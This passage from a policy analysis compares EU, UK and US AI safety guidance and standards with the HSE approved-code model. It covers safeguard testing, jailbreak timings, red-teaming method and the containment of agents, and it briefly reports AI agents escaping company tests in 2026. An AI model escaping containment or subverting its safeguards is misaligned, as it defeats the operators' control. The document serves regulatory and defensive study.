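The Code's signatories set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that the Code is applied coherently. The Taskforce now handles some questions of interpretation, so companies help to work out what their own commitments mean. This arrangement is comparable to HSE's dealings with trade bodies, and it is sound as long as the AI Office is willing to overrule the Taskforce's members.

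The European Commission has also started to publish interpretation of the Code under its own name. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), issued on 28 October, covers Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. It draws on legal analysis and best practices from other safety-critical industries to set out priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

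Measure 8.1 is among the clearest parts of the Code. A signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how the company manages it, and assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate. The Code presumes that a company has fulfilled the measure if it follows a specified pattern, as appropriate for the risks of its models. For example, a board committee oversees the risk, and the executive who monitors it does not also run research or product development. This presumption is the closest the Code comes to having the effect of an approved code, but it applies only to the measure, not to the Act.

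The report on Commitment 8 resembles HSE's arrangement on a small scale, with detailed guidance supplementing a more lasting code. It also draws on other safety-critical industries, not just on what AI providers accept among themselves. The Commission could publish similar guidance on Measure 5.1, with test methods and performance levels for particular safeguards, without needing the signatories to sign a new text.

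## UK government guidance: the 2023 catalogue and the AI Security Institute

HSE may recognise guidance from other government departments as good practice, so a British regulator for frontier AI would probably start with its own government's publications. The main texts are a 2023 catalogue of safety practices and the papers of the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

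### A guide for readers of company policies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out on 27 October 2023, five days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, and it wrote the catalogue to help people interpret and compare them. It sorted the practices into nine groups:

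- responsible capability scaling, which means tightening safeguards as models become more capable
- model evaluations and red-teaming
- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including protection of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material, such as watermarks
- research on the risks of AI
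- preventing and monitoring misuse
- controls and audits of training data

Many leading companies had already made commitments on six of these in July 2023. The exceptions were capability scaling, misuse and training data.

Some companies were already following some of the practices, while other practices were only being discussed in universities and civil society. The government rarely says which. It does say that developers already publish model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits) and that some other reporting practices are for future consideration. A regulator that works as HSE does would need to know whether each practice is already in use, because an untried proposal gives little evidence of cost or feasibility.

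The government called the catalogue "a guide for readers of frontier AI companies' AI safety policies" and a "potential menu" for the few companies at the cutting edge. It told readers not to treat the catalogue as mandatory policy, and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. It also warned that some practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

### How precise the catalogue is

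Under responsible capability scaling, a developer assesses a model's risks before building and releasing it, sets "risk thresholds" in advance, and commits to specific safeguards at each threshold. If a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the developer should be prepared to pause. The government wants each threshold defined by specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model has reached it.

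A threshold of that kind would be specific enough for any inspector to apply, but the catalogue does not contain one. Its example is a company that wants to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", and two observers could easily disagree about what counts as significant. The government concedes that the science of evaluation is too young for a fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. It suggests setting thresholds conservatively, with lower buffer thresholds that trigger action early.

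Under the same group of practices, a company should reassess the remaining risk after adding safeguards. The government suggests that the company might accept this risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), but offers this only as an example of a criterion the company could choose. The company would also judge for itself whether it had met the criterion, with no inspector to disagree and no court to decide whether a cost was grossly disproportionate.

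The group on misuse is more concrete about what to install. Its suggestions include:

- filters on what goes into and comes out of the model, trained on examples of jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards)
- rejection sampling, in which the system generates several answers and shows the user only the least harmful
- warnings, limits or bans for users whose requests the filters repeatedly block
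- identity checks that become stricter for more dangerous capabilities or for access with fewer safeguards
- the ability to withdraw a model quickly, with periodic rehearsals

An inspector could find out whether a developer had each of these. It would be harder to establish whether they worked well enough, because the government gives no success rate for the filters and no capability level at which identity checks become necessary. It says that in severe cases investigators may need usage logs from several months earlier, but it sets no minimum period for keeping records, whereas HSE's legionella code does.

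Most of the misuse practices depend on the developer running the model on its own servers and being able to monitor how people use it. The government acknowledges that many of them are unavailable to a developer that releases its model's weights for anyone to download. This acknowledgement helps define the practices' scope, as HSE requires, but openly released models still have much less guidance.

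The catalogue better meets HSE's condition on weighing benefits against sacrifices. It recommends that developers regularly assess how much safeguards burden users, for instance by sampling blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless. It also includes a measure that tackles risk at source, removing dangerous material from training data, but warns that a model may still work out the missing information. Developers would therefore need other safeguards.

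### What later texts took up

Many of the catalogue's suggestions reappear in the EU Code as commitments.

| Subject | UK catalogue, 2023 | EU Code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Set testable thresholds, with buffers | Must set measurable capability tiers and a safety margin |
| Outside testing | Let independent evaluators test the model, if possible without its safeguards | Independent evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions |
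| Incidents | Report the most serious as soon as possible | First report due within 2 to 15 days |
| Misuse safeguards | Filters, training to refuse and restricted access, among other options | Safeguards must be "appropriate", with similar measures as examples |

The resemblance shows that several voluntary practices in the British text were definite enough for another authority to turn into commitments within two years. It does not prove that the Code's drafters borrowed from that text, because companies and researchers were already discussing these ideas.

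Capability scaling has also spread through company policies. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve companies published safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, and new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements.

One of the catalogue's more demanding ideas is that developers should justify a training run to the government before it starts, whereas the Code's Model Report is normally due only by the time the model goes on the market.

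The government expected to update its list regularly, but the official page still shows only the original publication date. Some of the text is still relevant. It treats internal use of a model as a stage that may need its own safeguards, and the escapes from company tests in 2026 made this an obvious concern. But it has no advice on containing an AI agent during a test.

The catalogue has almost no authority. As a government publication, it is the kind of text that HSE may recognise, but the government expressly declined to recommend any combination of its practices. Developers face no legal consequence for ignoring it and gain no legal protection by following it. It is moderately specific about the kinds of measure a developer might adopt, but vague about how well they should work.

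The drafting was reasonably independent. The government had the final say, and the contributors it thanks are research institutes, academics, a professional body and civil society groups. It also showed the text to the companies that were publishing safety policies, but HSE would not object to that kind of consultation. The catalogue's weakness is that each company decides which practices suit it. A regulator could still use it as a checklist and ask a developer why it had left out a measure that the government listed in 2023.

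### The Institute's method for testing safeguards

The AI Security Institute dates from November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its most useful guidance for this purpose concerns misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from obtaining harmful information or actions from a model. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that together form a plan for assessing them, and an accompanying template turns the plan into questions for developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains the steps:

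1. **State the requirements.** The developer writes down what its safeguards must achieve, which attackers it has in mind and what it is assuming. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** These may stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, keep attackers from reaching the system at all, or maintain the other defences over time. Measures against theft of the model are outside the guidance.
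3. **Collect evidence.** The developer can use red-teaming, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. **Plan to reassess.** A safeguard that was strong at release may fail against a new jailbreak, so the developer needs a schedule for regular checks.
5. **Decide whether this is enough.** The developer argues from the evidence and the schedule that its safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. The Institute sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the argument and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

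The plan resembles the written scheme of control in HSE's legionella code, and an outsider could use it to find gaps in a developer's reasoning. For example, they could see that a company had tested its filter only against amateurs when its stated requirement covered organised criminals.

The first step is the difficult one, because a requirement that safeguards must "prevent" misuse is absolute if read literally, and no current safeguard is likely to meet it. When the Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, every system it had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A developer therefore has to settle for something less than prevention, and both the Institute and the EU Code leave the developer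 to choose how much less.

The Institute does have measurements that could help to set a level. Its red-teamers needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. The department describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. A regulator could turn such a measurement into a minimum, for instance by requiring a safeguard to withstand a skilled team for a set number of hours. The number would depend heavily on who attacked the system and what access they had, and it could soon be out of date. The Institute has not proposed such a minimum, and the department says the trends report is not intended to make policy recommendations.

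*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, also finds "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. It proposes that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They would report separately for each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms. The report also sketches composite "safeguard levels" for judging whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers. If the Institute adopted something like these levels, its guidance would be much closer to HSE's figures for hot water.

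### From a test result to a level of risk

Knowing that a jailbreak takes six hours is of limited use without an estimate of how much harm those six hours prevent. The Institute has tried to connect the two through a safety case. Following a Ministry of Defence standard, it defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

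*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the Institute wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, follows a hypothetical developer through the argument. Red-teamers first estimate how much time and effort attackers would need to evade the safeguards. The developer then puts the results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the model's release would add to the existing risk:

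uplift = risk with the safeguarded model − risk without the model

To find the first term, the developer estimates the risk from an unprotected model and how far the safeguards reduce it by making misuse slower and harder. If a certain kind of attack would kill 10 people a year on average without the model, 30 with an unprotected model and 12 with a safeguarded one, the uplift is 12 − 10, or two deaths a year.

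A regulator could use the same model for an ALARP judgement. If an additional filter would cut the 12 deaths a year to 11, its benefit B is one death avoided a year, and the developer would have to add it unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to that benefit. The regulator could also use the model to check whether an unusual safeguard protects people as well as the standard one, a comparison that HSE's rule on alternatives requires.

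The calculation depends on some very uncertain inputs. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a chemical attack with an AI assistant, or how many of them would give up after a day of failed jailbreaks. HSE is wary of probability estimates for such hazards, so its inspectors would probably treat an uplift figure as supporting evidence at most.

In the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer must also keep the argument current after release by using a continuous signal of risk, such as results from a programme that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. When the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves its safeguards or changes how it offers the model. The Institute presents the approach as one possible path and expects developers to adapt the thresholds to their circumstances. That flexibility suits research, but a minimum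 standard could not let each company choose its own threshold.

#### Sketches for more capable models

The Institute's material on loss of human control is much less developed. Its *Safety cases at AISI* explained that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, because too many scientific questions were open. Researchers disagree, for instance, on whether sufficiently capable models would try to subvert their safeguards, and on whether human oversight can keep up with them. The Institute planned to publish sketches of safety cases instead, in collaboration with research groups and two frontier AI companies.

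The simplest kind of safety case argues that a model is not capable enough to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) makes this argument for cyberattacks and describes it as a proof of concept with significant uncertainties. The argument gets weaker as models improve. In the Institute's tests, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Once a model is capable of serious damage, the developer must argue that the safeguards are strong or that the model is reliable, and the evidence for these arguments is less settled.

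*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of frontier AI safety cases, lists work by the Institute, other research groups and AI companies on the safety of advanced models. It reports that none of the cited work on alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend) had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly. HSE does not require peer review, but it does look for a consensus, and the Institute's own list of disagreements shows that the field is far from one.

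### Expertise without enforcement

The Institute writes guidance and tests models, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or to act on the results. HSE, by contrast, inspects workplaces and prosecutes offenders as well as writing guidance. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the Institute "is not a regulator". It warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

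Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, but point out that its access depends on the companies' goodwill. That goodwill might not be enough, as became clear in autumn 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models.

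The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* is more cautious. It cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review, and notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. But the Institute wrote in September that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He admitted that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

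These interruptions matter for the guidance as well as the tests, because the Institute based its safeguard principles on its experience of evaluating real systems and expects to update them as the field advances. If it lost access to new models, its advice would gradually become outdated.

The committee wants Parliament to create a separate regulator. The Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the Institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. The regulator could order independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. There is a good case for keeping it separate from the Institute, because companies may be more willing to show unfinished models to testers who cannot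 punish them. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power or obligation on developers.

For now, the Institute's guidance has little more authority than the catalogue, because developers can ignore its recommended principles and template without penalty. The guidance is specific enough about procedure that an outsider can check whether a developer has completed each of the five steps, but it doesn't define what counts as a pass and includes little on how to control highly capable models.

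The Institute is a state body, so no developer can veto its text, and it is more independent than any company or trade association. It consulted frontier developers on the principles and worked with two on safety cases, which is sensible given how much they know. The greater concern is that it needs the same companies' permission to see their models. There is no evidence that this has softened its guidance, but a body with a legal right of access would not have to worry about offending developers.

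### Institutes in other countries

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Governments have agreed to link such institutes in an international network. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the earliest of them as governmental, technical institutions for evaluating advanced AI and contributing to its safety. A British regulator would give more weight to practice that several of these bodies had agreed on than to the view of one.

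The British and American institutes jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 model and a model from Anthropic before release, according to the AI Security Institute's list of publications. Joint tests let evaluators compare their methods, but each published result describes one model at one time and gives other developers no rule to follow. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the American institute's annual allocation at about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

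Agreement on test methods and pass marks would be more useful to a regulator than further joint tests. 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham has offered the Institute's expertise to other countries and that the Institute will publish international standards for discussion. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. These checks would be easier to compare if the experts in each country used the same tests.

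## NIST guidance and the US laws that give standards weight

The US institute that tests AI models alongside its British counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST, founded in 1901, keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) credits it with setting American standards for data encryption. NIST does not license, inspect or fine AI developers. Its AI guidance has legal consequences only if a body with more power, such as a legislature, a court or a government buyer, decides to use it.

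NIST also does not fit clearly into HSE's hierarchy of sources, because it is not a British government department or one of the British, European or international standards bodies whose standards HSE may recognise. Section 16 of the 1974 Act allows HSE to approve codes written by others, so a British AI regulator with the same powers could still approve a NIST text.

The part of NIST that works on frontier AI has had three names. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a pivot away from "safety". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (hereafter "the Center"). The new term does not refer to a new kind of system, since a recent executive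 order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The general frameworks

NIST's best-known AI text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST developed it through a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops. Under its four functions, an organisation should *govern* its AI work by assigning responsibilities, *map* the context and the risks, *measure* those risks, and *manage* them by deciding how to respond to each.

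The framework is meant for any organisation that designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, from a hospital buying scheduling software to a laboratory training a frontier model. Because its scope is so broad, each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. A developer could work through all four functions and still release a model whose filter fails half the time, as long as it had measured the failure rate and judged the remaining risk tolerable.

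NIST describes its *AI Risk Management Framework* as voluntary and under revision. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. These deletions would hardly affect safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but the instruction shows how easily an administration can have the text rewritten. By contrast, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has to consult before it revises an approved code of practice.

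A companion text, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, identifies risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions to address them. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) reported that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the profile, among other publications. Organisations choose the actions that suit their goals and priorities, so the profile has the same weakness as the framework it supplements. In April 2026 NIST proposed another profile, for critical infrastructure operators that use AI rather than for companies that build frontier models.

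### The draft on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), the third document, is much closer to what a safety inspector would want. It covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. It deals only with deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop a biological weapon, mount a cyberattack or generate sexual images of children, and leaves out accidents.

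The AI Safety Institute published this second draft of the document in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and invited comments until 15 March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated that same month, lists it as a second public draft, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it since. President Trump removed part of its legal basis when he revoked Biden's executive order on the day he took office.

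NIST sets seven objectives, with 20 practices under them. For each practice, NIST recommends how to carry it out well and gives examples of records that would show whether the developer had done so.

| Objective | Practices | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast capabilities from similar models already in use; describe who might misuse the model and how; assess the likelihood and impact | The models used for comparison; a risk assessment for each threat |
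| 2. Plan to manage it | Match safeguards to expected capabilities; plan resources and timelines | Why the safeguards are adequate; what happens if they are not |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access | Assess the risk of theft; maintain enough security to prevent it | Results of security tests; a summary of the measures |
| 4. Measure the risk | Test for dangerous capabilities before release; red-team the safeguards | Methods in enough detail to reproduce; the red team's expertise, time and access |
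| 5. Mitigate it before deployment | Install safeguards in proportion to the risk; assess the remaining risk; change or delay the release if necessary | The safeguards and the evidence for them; the basis for the decision to release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for misuse; respond to incidents; open reporting channels; protect outside researchers from legal action; pay for reports of flaws | How monitoring works and how the company checks it; the policies for researchers |
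| 7. Disclose practices | Publish transparency reports; share information with other companies; report misuse incidents | The public report; an example of an incident the company would report |

The records make the draft more useful to an inspector than the Risk Management Framework is. A developer may achieve an objective another way, but NIST suggests that it document the alternative just as fully and explain why it works at least as well. HSE asks almost the same of a business that departs from recognised good practice.

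#### How to attack a safeguard

AI 800-1 is more detailed than the general framework, most clearly on red-teaming. The framework lets a developer measure its risks by whatever means it finds suitable. In AI 800-1, NIST recommends giving the red team a defined goal and a measure of success, and choosing members for their expertise and their independence from the developer. It also recommends that the team know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would.

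The developer then compares the team's skills, resources and time with those of the attacker it has in mind. If the team is weaker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or splitting a hard task into parts. Testers often have to use a harmless substitute for the real task, and NIST wants the substitute to be at least as easy. Otherwise, a failed attack might show only that the substitute was too hard.

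An appendix on chemical and biological misuse lists example attackers that a developer can start from, including a lone actor with little expertise, a scientist with a doctorate, and an organised violent group with some funding. A safeguard that stops the lone actor may do nothing against the organised group, so a developer that records which attacker it tested for gives others a specific claim to examine.

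Developers can reduce the cost of testing a model's capabilities by starting with a task much easier than the harmful one. For example, a model that cannot find flaws in short snippets of code is unlikely to find them in real software. If the model passes, the developer has to move on to more expensive and realistic tests. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, so developers will have fewer inexpensive ways to rule out a danger.

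#### What counts as enough

NIST groups its example safeguards under six headings:

- improving training, for instance by filtering dangerous data, teaching the model to refuse, or making safeguards harder to remove by further training
- detecting and blocking attempted misuse
- limiting who can use the riskiest capabilities, including the developer's own staff
- releasing the model in stages
- working with others on protections outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA
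- changing or delaying development if no available safeguard is sufficient

NIST does not rank these by preference, whereas HSE would. It warns that safeguards vary widely in effectiveness and tells developers to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it. It also suggests a margin of safety between the developer's estimate of the risk and the risk the model may actually pose once released, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain harms.

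NIST sets no pass mark, so the developer decides the size of the margin and the acceptable risk. If skilled testers beat a filter once in every 200 attempts, a developer following AI 800-1 would record who the testers were and how long they had, allow for stronger attackers, and then apply its own risk tolerance. NIST asks developers to consider the costs and benefits of each safeguard, but they may leave one out even if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. NIST also accepts that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources, whereas HSE disregards both.

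The firmest recommendation, on model theft, is that if a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the developer should build it only once the risk of unauthorised access is sufficiently low, and should adjust or halt development if that risk rises. NIST again does not quantify "sufficiently", though it refers developers to its separate, more detailed cybersecurity controls.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, thought the first draft claimed too much and asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed on how to carry them out. Its members would benefit from softer wording, but such labels would also help a regulator. NIST concedes in the second draft that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully and that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. It does not identify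 which of the 20 practices these limitations affect.

### What the Center has published since

Since 2025 the Center has concentrated on measurement. Its 2026 work, as listed by NIST, includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and a paper, NIST AI 800-3, on the statistical validity of evaluations. Both help people test models, but neither specifies which safeguards a developer should install.

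NIST's (2026) report on monitoring AI after release is closer to the subject. It draws on three workshops and a literature review, and mostly describes gaps, barriers and open questions. Contributors repeatedly called for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring. HSE recognises good practice by consensus, and the report is evidence that experts have not yet reached consensus on monitoring.

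The Center has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. This may prove important because a government buyer can refuse to purchase a model that fails a test, while NIST can only publish the result.

#### Controlling agents during tests

In 2026, AI agents escaped from company tests without anyone misusing them, which exposed a gap in AI 800-1 because it focuses on misuse. In October, the Center, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addressed the gap with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

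The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without anyone's instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. They do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause if an attacker tricked the agent into it. They also define near misses, which came reasonably close to doing such damage, so that companies can learn from them.

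The ten practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Many of the preparatory steps are concrete:

- give each agent only the access that its task requires
- use computing infrastructure once where possible, and keep agents from communicating outside the intended channels
- restrict network connections to an approved list where possible, and route them through a monitored gateway
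- look for ways in which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved
- build a means of stopping agents quickly
- have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them

An inspector could easily check the approved list of connections. NIST, NSA and CISA also tie many of the steps to numbered controls in NIST's cybersecurity framework, which security auditors already know. They want companies to score the severity of incidents but leave the scoring system to future work, so for now two companies could give the same escape very different scores.

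The three agencies wrote the practices themselves, with comments from a task group of the Center's consortium, many of whose members are companies.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), issued on 2 November, reports on a meeting of more than 400 people. It lists planned work, including an update to NIST's main guide on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers.

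CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September. Without the text, a foreign regulator cannot recognise the framework as good practice, and no one can check whether a developer has followed it.

### State laws that point to standards

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and gives AI standards some legal weight. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million.

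Such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. Under the bill text of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the framework describes how the company "approaches" several matters, including incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law names no specific standard, so a company could cite the Risk Management Framework, AI 800-1, an international standard or all three.

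Summaries of the law tend to make this duty sound stronger than it is. The announcement by the Governor of California (2025) refers to a company describing how it "has incorporated" standards, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to a developer's "alignment" with them. Under the bill's wording, a company that had considered NIST's guidance and adopted little of it could comply with the duty to describe its approach by saying so.

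The duty still has some force, because the developer must also implement the framework it publishes. If a company writes in its framework that it red-teams safeguards as NIST recommends, it has committed to following guidance that was voluntary, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. But the company chooses which commitments to make, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to mention standards only in general terms.

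Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes a model closer to the British one. The advocacy group wants Congress to let federal agencies set and enforce formal standards, drawing on the best of what companies have already promised. An agency with that power could make AI 800-1 a minimum requirement. Under SB 53, no official decides whether the standards a company picks are good enough.

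Other states have moved towards disclosure or outside checks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish their safety policies. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, and two Californian measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside verification of AI. If a law does not supply criteria for an audit, the auditor can compare a developer with its own policy, which tests honesty more than safety, or can use a published standard. NIST's documents would be an obvious choice of standard, and repeated use by auditors could strengthen the documents' standing.

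The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in the White House accord of 29 September 2026.

### Negligence

American courts could give NIST's guidance legal effect without a new statute. A person who suffers harm can sue a company for negligence, and must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Published standards can help a court decide what reasonable care required.

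*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in this way. It relies on a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The owner argued that few tugs carried one, but the court found the tug inadequately equipped because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost when the tug missed a weather warning. An entire industry can therefore fall short of reasonable care. HSE gives its inspectors much the same warning, that a practice can be universal and still be inadequate.

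The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the comparison as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of the harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a safeguard would eliminate a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, so P × L is $500,000. Under the formula, omitting the safeguard would be negligent if it cost $400,000 but not if it cost $2 million. ALARP is stricter. With a proportion factor of five, a British duty-holder would have to spend up to $2.5 million. American courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and nobody has reliable values of P for catastrophic misuse of AI.

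The tugboat case supports only part of the claim about voluntary standards. It establishes that following a low industry custom is not a complete defence, but the court decided by comparing costs and losses, so the case does not establish that a company must follow a published standard. A court can treat AI 800-1 as evidence of what careful developers do, but it can also find that a company took reasonable care without following it, or that following it was not enough. Breaking a safety statute often has a stronger effect, because in many states that alone can establish carelessness.

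Kierans and colleagues are more careful about the Risk Management Framework specifically, crediting it only with "potential legal weight". In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring similarly tells clients that another voluntary NIST text could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. No American court appears to have held a frontier developer negligent for departing from NIST's guidance.

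How much a standard helps a plaintiff also depends on its wording. The Risk Management Framework would add little to most cases, because a developer that set its own risk tolerance has followed it. AI 800-1 would help more, because a developer that relied on an untested filter would have to explain why it ignored a government recommendation to test it. The developer's lawyers would reply that the recommendation comes from an unfinished draft, and that NIST itself accepts that some practices do not suit every context.

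The plaintiff would still have to prove causation. When a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal was responsible, or that the same information was available elsewhere. Companies hold most of the evidence about their safeguards, so a plaintiff may find it hard to show that a better filter would have prevented the attack. The frameworks that SB 53 requires could help by making a company's own account of its safeguards public.

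Negligence law also applies mainly after someone has been hurt. The prospect of damages encourages companies to take care, but less so when the possible harm exceeds what they could pay for. Kierans and colleagues recognise this problem in nuclear power, where Congress capped liability for accidents in 1957. They recommend a more detailed version of NIST's framework, with a federal body to certify that developers follow it and limits on liability as an incentive. This would require legislation and would give NIST's guidance the official enforcer it now lacks.

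## Management-system standards and technical standards

HSE can recognise international standards as good practice. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, a type of standard that covers how an organisation should manage a risk but leaves the organisation to choose the level of safety. A technical standard sets measures, tests or performance levels for the product itself. The difference matters to an inspector because a company can follow a management-system standard and still have weak safeguards.

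### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The standard is meant for any organisation that provides or uses AI products or services, according to the abstract published by IEC (2023). Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* outlines. An AI developer that followed them would take roughly these steps:

1. It decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and considers what customers, regulators and others expect of it.
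2. Its leaders adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
3. It sets criteria for the risks it will accept, and assesses its risks against them.
4. It chooses controls for the risks that need treatment.
5. It assesses how its AI systems could affect people and society.
6. It monitors the results, carries out internal audits and puts the findings to a management review.
7. It corrects whatever has gone wrong and improves the system.

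An annex lists 38 controls for the fourth step, on subjects such as data governance, system development and relations with suppliers. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* explains that a company selects the controls that apply, justifies leaving out the rest and records its decisions in a "statement of applicability". The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023) shows that another annex has headings for robustness, safety and security.

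In the earlier example, skilled testers beat the nerve-agent filter once in every 200 attempts. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer would put someone in charge of the filter, keep and review the test results, and compare them with criteria it had set itself. An auditor could object if the developer had ignored those criteria or never tested the filter, but could not use the standard to call the filter too weak, because the standard sets no acceptable failure rate.

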